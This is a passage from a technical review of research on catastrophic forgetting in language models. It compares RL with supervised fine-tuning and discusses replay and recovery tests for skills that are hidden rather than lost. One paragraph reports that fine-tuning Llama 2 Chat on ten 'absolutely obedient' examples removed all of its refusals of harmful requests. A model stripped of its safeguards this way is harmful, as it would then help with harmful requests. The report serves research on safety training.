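A correlation this strong could still arise if RL reduced both KL and forgetting for some other reason. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in two ways with the image classifier. First, they calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL from the starting model, then trained on them with ordinary SFT. This model kept more of its clothing knowledge than the RL models did. Second, they used SFT to train a model on the outputs of an RL-trained model, and the new model matched the RL-trained one on both tasks.

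Both results count against the idea that SFT itself causes the extra forgetting. They also count against overfitting as an explanation, since the same procedure did much more or less damage depending on which correct labels it used. A model can fit its training answers closely without losing much capability if those answers are similar to what it already produced.

The first test has no direct equivalent for language tasks, because nobody can calculate the ideal answers in this way. The second test has an equivalent in *Retaining by Doing*, which trained language models with SFT on answers that a model had produced during GRPO training. These models gained slightly less on the new task than the GRPO models and forgot slightly more, but they forgot far less than models trained with ordinary SFT.

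Why RL finds nearby solutions is easiest to see with a single prompt. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Rewarding correct answers pushes it toward A at 67% and B at 33%, which are its old proportions with the wrong answers removed. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other set of always-correct probabilities is closer to the original. If q is any such set, p is the original and p₊ is the original with wrong answers removed, then

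KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p₊) − log p(correct)

The last term does not depend on q, so the distance is smallest when q equals p₊. In the example, the minimum is −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51. An SFT dataset containing only answer B would push the model to a distance of −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61, although B is just as correct.

The proof extends to a full RL run only under mathematical conditions that neural networks do not generally satisfy. It also concerns the reverse KL, whereas the forward KL predicted forgetting best. The proof therefore gives a plausible reason for RL's behavior but does not guarantee that behavior.

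### Where the law fits less well

*Retaining by Doing* confirmed that RL models stay closer to the starting model and forget less, but found a weaker relationship between distance and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did. Across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52. Squaring this gives 0.27, compared with 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, although the 0.71 came from fitting a curve rather than a straight line.

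The correlation is weak partly because it combines the tasks. The KL values after SFT ranged from 3 to 61 for instruction following and general knowledge, but from about 800 to 1,250 for Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. When each task is taken separately, the same figures give a correlation of about 0.75 for instruction following and 0.9 for each of the others. Each correlation is based on only six models and mostly reflects the gap between RL and SFT, but the results suggest that KL is more useful for comparing runs on one task than for comparing different tasks.

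Even on a single task, KL did not reliably predict which SFT model forgot more. One set of models was trained on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and another on the starting model's own correct answers. In four of the six comparisons between them, the model with the larger KL forgot less. For instance, after training on general knowledge, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks with its own answers (KL 39.3) and 28.9 points with the larger model's answers (KL 48.4).

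That result also shows that training on the starting model's own answers is not enough to prevent forgetting. The 1-billion-parameter Llama trained this way moved almost ten times as far from its starting point as the GRPO model, which had a KL of 4.1. SFT kept pushing it toward one fixed set of answers for two epochs. Lowering the learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then scored lower on the new task, even with more epochs.

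Generating fresh answers at the start of each epoch worked much better. Models trained this way matched or exceeded the new-task accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. This resembles Sheikh's result, in which a model withstood later training if it had seen a new solution each time it revisited a problem, but not if the solutions were repeated. The effect of the answers' distance from the model can therefore depend on how the model fits them, and heavy training on a fixed set can cause forgetting even when the answers start out close.

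### The model's own answers or its mistakes

RL differs from SFT in two ways that might explain its advantage. It trains on answers the current model has just written (on-policy data), and it usually lowers the probability of wrong answers (negative examples). Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences by training on the chemistry task with four methods.

| Method | Current model's own answers | Negative examples | Forgetting |
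|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Reinforcing correct answers only | Yes | No | Low |
| SimPO, a preference method | No | Yes | High |
| SFT | No | No | High |

Both methods that used the model's own answers also reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence. On this task, the advantage therefore came from on-policy data, not from negative examples.

*Retaining by Doing* reached the same conclusion by comparing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older RL method. In this study, REINFORCE used the plain reward of 1 or 0, without comparing answers within a group. The first figure in each cell below is the gain on the new task in percentage points, and the second is the average loss on other tasks, where a negative number means an improvement.

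| Model and method | Countdown | General knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 25.5 / 36.4 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 7.5 / −0.8 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 10.4 / 29.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 11.9 / −0.1 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
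| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 29.2 / −0.3 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 |

On Countdown, GRPO learned far more than SFT and forgot almost nothing, so its lower forgetting cannot be the result of learning less. SFT learned more on instruction following, which makes that comparison less clear. REINFORCE also learned much less than GRPO in some settings, so its low forgetting is less informative. The best evidence for REINFORCE is from Qwen on Countdown, where REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT and lost nothing on other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except in Llama models trained on instruction following, so the penalty does not explain the general result.

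Some of the SFT losses are probably failures to answer normally rather than lost knowledge. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown, an arithmetic game, but was 42.0% after RL on the same game. SFT on an arithmetic game is unlikely to have erased everything the model knew about conversation.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven image-and-text tasks in sequence. SFT lowered its score on MMMU, a general test with images, from 52.1% to 40.1%, while RL raised it to 54.2%. Shenfeld and colleagues took the paper's explanation to be negative examples, and *Retaining by Doing* took it to be the way GRPO scores answers. The June 2026 version of Lai and Zhao's paper instead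 emphasizes that RL learns mainly from problems the model can already partly solve.

This explanation is compatible with on-policy data being important, because RL can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes produces. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It also used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for RL, which may account for some of the difference in forgetting.

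RL's protection against forgetting probably has limits too. *Retaining by Doing* includes a simulation in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and a second must move to a new target. RL-style training moved the second curve and left the first largely unchanged, but it began to disturb the first when the target was farther away. None of the paper's language-model experiments tested such distant targets.

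### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, made a similar comparison with longer reasoning. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one SFT version on reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B and another on Qwen3-32B's answers with thinking off. They trained the RL version with GRPO, using only the correctness of its own answers as the reward.

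| Test (%) | Base model | SFT, thinking traces | SFT, no-thinking answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics tests, average | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Commonsense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

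The RL model and the model trained on thinking traces were fairly close in mathematics, but they differed by almost 28 points in instruction following. SFT on no-thinking answers lowered IFEval scores just as much, so long traces cannot be the only reason for this gap. Long traces may explain the loss on MC-TACO, which was large only after training on thinking traces.

The HaluEval results call for more caution because its questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% has almost certainly stopped giving answers the scorer can parse. The base model also scored below 50%. RL's advantage on this test may come mostly from answering in the expected format.

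SFT on mathematical traces does not always do this much harm. In Ren and colleagues' eight-epoch run, the same base model's IFEval score dipped early but ended higher than it started. Huan and colleagues may have tested their SFT models during a similar dip, or the difference may come from the traces or the test setup. Testing a series of checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations.

The output probabilities fit the KL account. On IFEval prompts, which were unrelated to the training problems, the KL from the base model was 0.283 for SFT on no-thinking answers and 0.019 for RL. Huan and colleagues also counted the tokens in a response that the base model would have ranked differently. When the prompt asked for a resignation email, the RL model's response contained 14 such tokens. The response from the SFT model trained on thinking traces contained 158, including many instances of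 "wait" and "alternatively," because SFT on mathematics had taught it to deliberate.

They also tested more than 20 released models and found that gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks more consistently in the RL-trained ones. However, released models differ in more than their training method, and Harmon and colleagues' survey found no such difference in transfer.

### Comparing attention heads

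Output probabilities do not show what training changed inside a model. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked at attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and searched each model for its "circuit," the heads that its answers to chemistry questions depended on.

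The starting model's circuit contained 297 heads, or 51.6% of the model's total. The RL model's circuit included about 68% of those heads, and the SFT model's included 52%. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that RL causes less forgetting because it preserves more of the original circuit.

The overlap after SFT is hardly more than chance. The SFT circuit contained 46% of all heads, so a random selection of that size would include about 46% of the heads in the original circuit. Either SFT rearranged the circuit almost completely or the search gives somewhat different results each time. Running the search several times on one unchanged model would show how much overlap to expect without any training. The circuit also concerns chemistry, the subject of the new training, so its survival is only indirect evidence about old skills such as commonsense or programming.

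The RL model had a larger KL divergence from the starting model than the SFT model did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the KL law, because the researchers measured KL on old tasks and the law concerns KL on the new one. Their RL run also started from the SFT model, so they were comparing SFT with SFT followed by RL. If the result holds up, RL may have restored heads that SFT had disturbed, much as it restored some of the skills lost during SFT in the card game.

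### Problems a model solves and then loses

RL has a good record of preserving other skills, but it can make a model lose correct answers within the subject it is training on. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and tested eight checkpoints from each run. They counted the questions that an earlier checkpoint answered correctly but the final one answered wrongly, and called this temporal forgetting.

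For Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO, this happened on 15.8% of 500 MATH problems and 40.9% of the science questions in GPQA. With SFT, the figures were 16.8% and 56.1%. The paper's abstract calls such figures shares of the final errors, but by the paper's definition they are shares of all questions.

The GPQA figures are mostly uninformative. With four options per question, a model that guessed independently at all eight checkpoints would answer about 65% of questions correctly at least once but incorrectly at the last checkpoint. Guessing is less likely to explain the MATH figures because those problems have free-form answers. But each checkpoint gave only one answer per problem, and a model that can solve a problem half the time may switch between right and wrong without learning or forgetting anything.

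Li and colleagues also found that 64 attempts per problem solved more of AIME 2024 when they were spread over eight checkpoints than when they all came from the last one, with a difference in pass@64 of more than 19 points. Different checkpoints could therefore solve different problems, which suggests that some of the losses were real.

### Measuring gains and losses during RL

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, reduced the noise by sampling many answers to each problem and tracking its success rate. They define two quantities, each averaged over all test problems:

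attained gain = best success rate so far − success rate before training

unrecovered loss = best success rate so far − current success rate

If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 20% to 70% and then falls to 40%, the attained gain is 50 points and the unrecovered loss is 30. The net gain is the difference, 20 points, and does not depend on the best rate. As in the survey of released models, an average score shows only the net gain.

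This forgetting is called "endogenous" because it arises from the training process itself, even when the set of problems never changes. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. With eight answers per group, a problem that the model solves 95% of the time produces an all-correct group about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). As the model improves, training shifts toward harder problems, and the answers it reinforces change too. Skills that no longer receive much training can then decline. If the model stops producing any correct answers to a problem, RL has none to reinforce and can't recover the lost ability from that problem.

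### The same answers in two orders

To test this explanation, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT on fresh copies of the starting model. One copy trained on the answers in the order RL had produced them, and the other in random order. Both made one pass through the answers with the same settings. The table gives the results for SFT in each order and for RL itself, using Qwen2.5-3B on held-out mathematics problems.

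| Training | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.5 | 63.6 |
| SFT, original order | 15.6 | 7.9 | 23.2 | 51.9 |
| SFT, shuffled | 14.0 | 3.6 | 26.0 | 59.4 |
| RL | 17.2 | 9.6 | 23.1 | 54.0 |
| RL with replay | 13.4 | 3.4 | 25.5 | 62.7 |

The figures are consistent with the definitions. In the original order, the net gain is 15.6 − 7.9 = 7.7 points, which raises pass@1 from 15.5% to 23.2%. In the shuffled run, the gain is 10.4 points, which gives 25.9%, within rounding of the reported 26.0%.

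The two SFT runs used the same answers, the same number of times, for the same number of updates, and differed only in the order of the answers. Neither the content of the data nor repetition can therefore explain why one run lost more than twice as much as the other. The model trained in the original order reached a slightly higher peak on individual problems but kept less of what it had learned.

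The training loss is also evidence against overfitting. In a Llama model trained on code, the shuffled and ordered runs had similar loss on the current batch. On earlier batches, the loss kept falling in the shuffled run, but in the ordered run it leveled off and then slowly rose. The ordered run, which forgot more, therefore fit its past training data less closely, whereas overfitting would produce a closer fit.

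The ordered run used no RL updates but ended close to RL on both pass@1 and pass@64. Much of the forgetting in RL may therefore come from the order of the answers rather than from how RL learns from them. Order does not explain all of the lost coverage, because even in the shuffled run, pass@64 was 4.2 points below the starting model's.

Shen and colleagues tried six combinations of model and subject. In the original order, unrecovered loss was higher in all six, pass@64 was lower in five, and pass@1 was lower in four. The results were much the same when they kept the answers from entirely correct groups, which GRPO ignores.

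The absolute size of the loss is less certain. The highest of several noisy success rates tends to be an overestimate, which inflates both attained gain and unrecovered loss. Shen and colleagues describe a correction that chooses the best checkpoint with half of the answers and scores it with the other half. The difference in pass@64 supports the main result without this correction because it does not depend on choosing a best checkpoint.

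### Replaying earlier successes

A developer can't shuffle the answers in a live RL run because the model hasn't generated the later ones yet. Shen and colleagues instead stored correct answers as the model produced them and mixed some into each later update, favoring problems the model rarely solved. For these stored answers, they added an ordinary SFT loss with a weight of 0.1.

Replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven of the eight settings and raised pass@64 in all eight. For Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, unrecovered loss fell from 17.5 to 4.5 points and pass@1 rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. Attained gain fell from 28.2 to 22.1, so pass@1 rose because the model kept more of what it gained, not because it gained more.

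The exception was a puzzle in which letters stand for digits. Standard RL lost only 0.2 points there, compared with 1.7 for RL with replay, mainly because standard RL had stopped learning early. Its pass@1 was 31.8%, and replay raised this to 58.6% by continuing to train the model on solutions it no longer produced by itself.

On mathematics, a KL penalty limited what the model learned and still left more unrecovered loss than replay did. The penalty pulls the model toward its starting point, so it cannot protect a solution that the model first finds halfway through training. On code, where the starting model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, a strong penalty preserved nearly all of that coverage, but the model learned much less.

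Shen and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and measured forgetting only within the subject being trained. Their replayed answers also came from that subject, so the method might not help preserve an unrelated skill such as following formatting instructions. The experiments with logic, science and mathematics showed that the order in which a model trains on whole subjects can also matter in RL.

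## Tests that try to recover a lost skill

A recovery test takes a model that has lost a skill and checks whether a limited change brings it back. Researchers can reword the prompt, train the model a little more, or undo part of what the earlier training did to the weights. If the skill returns and the limited change could not have taught it, the weights still held the skill and the forgetting was spurious.

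Researchers keep test items out of the recovery data because a model retrained on a sentence stating a person's birthday could then give that birthday even if it had not remembered it. This is a strong safeguard for facts, since one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. It is weaker for skills such as following instructions, because practice with one formatting rule may also teach a model to follow others.

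### Changing only the prompt

Changing the prompt leaves a model's weights alone, so if a new prompt recovers a lost skill, that is good evidence that the weights still hold it. Palit and colleagues credit *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023), by Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan, with showing that a different prompt can restore capabilities lost in fine-tuning. According to *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing*, by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, Kotha's group traced forgetting to suppression, meaning that fine-tuning lowers performance on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. Fu and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-32B and found that repeating the user's instructions just before the answer improved instruction following.

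Failure to recover a skill this way is much weaker evidence, because another prompt might have worked. Prompts with solved examples also need care, since a model can pick up an answer format from the examples.

### Recovering facts about invented people

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, where they tested recovery on facts that a model could not guess. They trained a small model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, including a birthday, a university and an employer. They then trained it to answer questions about people from this group (the old task), and finally on questions about 20,000 people it had never seen (the new task).

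Accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps. By then the model had seen about 7,200 of the 120,000 new questions, none more than once, so overfitting can't explain the drop.

Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout the run, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the model at the end of the new task, which had answered 11% of the old questions correctly before this retraining.

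This recovery training used half of the old data, which came to at least 150,000 questions. But no amount of training on other people's universities would reveal where a particular person studied, and a guess would be right about once in 300 tries. The facts must therefore have survived in the weights, apart from perhaps the last 4%.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loss of "task alignment," the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a task. They found that the first 150 steps of training on the new task changed the weights in much the same space as training on the old task had, which suggests that they undid the earlier question-answering training. Freezing the bottom layers of the network during the new task raised final accuracy on the old one from 11% to 44%. Replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%.

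The collapse also depended on the size of the new task. There was little forgetting in runs with only 20 or 200 new people per task.

Another of their experiments shows why skills are harder to test than facts. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient assistant lowered its safety score, the share of harmful requests it resisted, from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. The original safety training may have survived, but a model can also learn to refuse from a few examples, and one that refused every request would score 100%. Training a model that had never had safety training on the same ten refusals would help to distinguish these possibilities.

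### A collapse that reverses without old data

Palit and colleagues found a case in which old facts returned without any recovery training. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people. Each group had its own half of the possible answers for each attribute. For example, people in group A might come only from one set of cities and people in group B only from the other. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

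Recall of group A's facts fell to 12%, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined again. Even at the lowest point, the correct answer ranked first among the answers in A's half for 86% of group A's facts. The model had come to favor the cities in B's half for everyone, rather than confusing Boston with other cities in A's half.

The timing suggests that learning the new facts drove the recovery. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, the lowest point came between step 34 and step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. When the new answers came from both halves, there was a slow decline without a collapse and recovery.

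### How a shared shift hides old facts

To explain this pattern, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model called an associative memory. It stores each fact as a link between a key, which represents the question, and a value, which represents the answer. Questions about hometowns are worded alike, so their keys have something in common. The key for fact i is

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

where μ is a vector that all the keys share, e_i is a random vector specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state, rescales that state to a fixed length (normalization), and uses a second matrix to give each possible answer a probability.

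The collapse begins because the new answers all lie in one half of the vocabulary. At first the network spreads its predictions over both halves, so every new fact pushes probability toward the same half. The keys overlap, so this common push also moves the hidden states of the old facts. If h is the hidden state of an old fact and δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts, then approximately

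dh/dt = −α · δ̄

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all move together and largely keep their relative positions. They also move quickly. With α = 0.5 and 128 new facts, the common part of the error affects each hidden state with a weight of 0.5, while the error specific to a new fact affects its own state with a weight of only 1/128. The network therefore learns which half the answers are in long before it learns the individual answers.

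Normalization makes the collapse worse at first and later reverses it. Suppose a hidden state has a shared part and an individual part, at right angles and each of length 1. After rescaling, the individual part is 71% as long as the whole state. If the shared part grows to 3, that figure falls to 32%, and the information that identifies the fact becomes harder to read.

Let s be the distance the old states have moved in the shared direction, σ the length of the individual parts, and d the number of dimensions. Then

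ds/dt = α√d · σ(σ·γ_shared − s·γ_individual) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Each γ measures how much one part of a new fact's state favors the correct answer over the network's current prediction. Early in training, the individual parts of the new facts favor wrong answers, so γ_individual is negative and the shift grows. Once the network learns the new facts, γ_individual becomes positive. By then γ_shared is close to zero, because the shared direction doesn't distinguish between answers in the same half. The right-hand side becomes negative, the shift shrinks, and the network recalls the old facts again. Without normalization, the equation reduces to ds/dt = α·γ_shared, which has no term to reverse the shift, so the collapse is permanent.

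Changes specific to each old fact are smaller, but they keep accumulating and cause the slow erosion. In the simple model, group A's recall fell as low as 17%, and removing the shared part of the weight change restored it to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the same edit raised recall from 55% to only 91%, so the shared shift no longer caused all of the loss.

Replaying a few old facts can protect access to many others without stopping their gradual erosion. When Palit and colleagues replayed 16 of group A's 128 facts, the lowest recall of the other 112 rose from 17% to 50%, but their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%.

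### Removing one direction from a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues then looked for the same shift in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. They tracked 422 real facts and fine-tuned the model on new facts about invented people or about real products and their manufacturers. At several points, they calculated how far each weight matrix had moved from its starting values and subtracted the strongest direction of that change. This direction accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. They restored the trained weights after each test, so the edits did not affect later training.

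The model recalled 87% of the old facts before fine-tuning. The table shows recall afterward, with and without the edit.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, edited | New facts, as trained | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
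| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect on the old facts, so the recovery came from removing that particular direction. There was no recovery training, so there was no recovery data that could have contained the old facts.

The edit also weakened the new facts, so it may simply have undone some of the fine-tuning. To test this, Palit and colleagues compared the edited model with an earlier checkpoint that recalled the same share of the new facts. For real products, at 66% recall of the new facts, the edited model recalled 79% of the old ones and the earlier checkpoint 72%. The edit did more than undo fine-tuning, but its 7-point advantage over stopping early was much smaller than the 24-point gain in the table.

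The model began to recover old facts during ordinary training only when the new facts were about invented people. Palit and colleagues suggest that this didn't happen with products because a product's name often hints at its manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training does not remove it. However, the two kinds of new facts differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

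Reasoning training probably resembles the product facts more closely, since almost every example rewards the habit of writing a long trace. If the same mechanism applies, continued training alone would not bring back skills hidden by that habit. This is speculative, because none of these experiments involved reasoning traces or following instructions.

### A control that never had the skill

Recovery training may teach a skill from scratch, so a rigorous test also involves training a control model that never had the skill. Hetherington and Seidenberg made a similar comparison between forgotten sums and new ones. Jain, Kirk and colleagues used a similar control with small language models that wrote children's stories in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023).

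Jain and colleagues took models that had learned to write stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to leave twists out, and then trained them to write twists again. A control model that had seen no twists in pretraining received the same training. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the control and for two fine-tuned versions that started at the same level.

| Steps of recovery training | Fine-tuned, version 1 | Fine-tuned, version 2 | Control |
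|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists relearned faster than the control, but by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. A researcher who tested only at the end, without a control, could have mistaken newly learned behavior for a recovered skill. The control's share had more than doubled after only 30 steps, so even a quick improvement isn't evidence of recovery unless it is faster than the control's.

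The exact differences are uncertain. All but one of the percentages in the paper's full table match multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories. The 13-point gap between version 2 and the control at 30 steps would then be a difference of two stories. The training loss is stronger evidence for the result, since within 30 to 300 steps it fell in the fine-tuned models to a level the controls never reached.

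In another experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to count one letter and then fine-tuned it to count another. In the hardest case, the model recovered the original skill in about 3,000 steps. A control that had previously learned to count only the other letter needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons also restored much of the original skill in some models. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning often adds a small "wrapper" around an existing skill and leaves the skill mostly unchanged.

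### When recovery becomes incomplete

Zhang and colleagues used recovery tests to look for the point where instruction tuning begins to erase knowledge. They trained Llama 2 base models on instruction data for ten epochs, then trained checkpoints from that run on about 40,000 passages of ordinary web text. They chose passages that the model could already predict well, so that this training would restore its familiarity with ordinary prose without adding much knowledge.

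In the early epochs, this training brought scores on MMLU and a set of science questions back to the base model's level or slightly above it. After about four epochs in the 7-billion-parameter model and two in the 13-billion-parameter model, it no longer fully restored them. Zhang and colleagues call the early losses pseudo forgetting and the later ones actual forgetting.

The losses were only a few points, with the smaller model's MMLU scores all between roughly 41% and 47%. The original base model had not received the extra web text, so the comparison was not quite fair. Giving it the same text would show whether scores above the base model's came from preserved knowledge or from the additional training. Incomplete recovery also doesn't prove that the knowledge was erased, since different recovery data might have restored more.

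The later checkpoints had also memorized more of the instruction data, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may have caused the lasting loss. If so, overfitting would help explain the erased knowledge. But the evidence is a correlation, and each further epoch also added weight updates, which could have caused the loss instead.

### Testing a reasoning model

The reasoning model that had trained repeatedly on the same solutions lost accuracy in the harsher instruction test. Its accuracy on competition problems fell even further, to 22.5%, in a second test that trained it on puzzles with bare answers. Sheikh tried to recover both losses, with and without changing the model's weights.

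| Recovery method | Share of loss recovered after instructions | Share recovered after bare-answer puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Add "Wait" when the model stops too soon | 41% | 6.5% |
| Stop the model from ending its turn during reasoning | 43% | None |
| Five updates on solutions to new mathematics problems | 98% | Nearly all |
| Twenty updates on reasoning about everyday requests | 98% | 97% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that the skill was hidden. The training data used there showed the model how to lay out its reasoning but contained almost no mathematics, so it could hardly have taught the model to solve competition problems. A version that had seen each solution only once barely improved after the same five updates on mathematics, so the updates did not raise scores in general.

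The first two rows show that a failed test can be misleading. Sheikh decided in advance to conclude that the model had lost the ability itself if these methods recovered less than half of the loss. Both recovered less than half, but a few training updates then recovered almost all of it.

Because the base model already had this skill, the result may not apply to skills first learned in post-training. Sheikh also trained models to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which the base model could almost never do within the length limit. The best version reached only 66.3%, and the harsher instruction test then eliminated the skill in every version. Recovery tests on those models would show whether a newly learned procedure survives as well as an older one does.

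Sheikh showed that a few updates can restore a complex skill, in this case reasoning lost during later instruction training. Users of reasoning models more often complain that instruction following was lost during reasoning training, and the result is only indirect evidence about that problem.

### Testing for hidden instruction following

In earlier work, Thede and colleagues' Llama models recovered instruct skills after preference training, which may mean that specialist training had hidden those skills. But preference training may also teach a model to follow instructions, and the comparison had no control model that lacked the skill. Similarly, some released models answer with numbers instead of letters, but a little format training would probably correct this in almost any model, so a correction would not be good evidence of a hidden skill.

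A better test would compare two reasoning models trained on the same traces, one starting from an instruct model and the other, a control, starting from the base model without the instruction stage. Researchers could briefly train both to follow a few types of formatting instruction, such as writing in lowercase, and test them on other types, such as avoiding commas. Suppose the original instruct model followed 80% of the test instructions, and both reasoning models follow about 45% before this recovery training. The table gives invented results after ten updates.

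| Reasoning model from the instruct model | Control from the base model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 52% | The first model still had much of the skill |
| 78% | 76% | The training teaches the skill quickly, so the test can't show whether it survived |
| 54% | 52% | The skill was erased, or the recovery data did not reach it |

Testing at several points would help, because the models might differ after ten updates and match after a thousand. The control should also start at a similar score, as in the twist experiment, since a model that begins closer to the target has less to learn.

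Even if the skill recovers, as in the first result in the table, the test would not show what had hidden it. Sheikh's model recovered almost completely, although repeating its training solutions had made it possible for the model to lose the skill. Recovery is therefore compatible with both overfitting and ordinary forgetting, and researchers still need the loss curves and repetition experiments to tell them apart.

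Researchers should also repeat the mathematics tests after recovery training, because lower scores could mean that the two kinds of data conflict or that the recovery training itself caused some forgetting.
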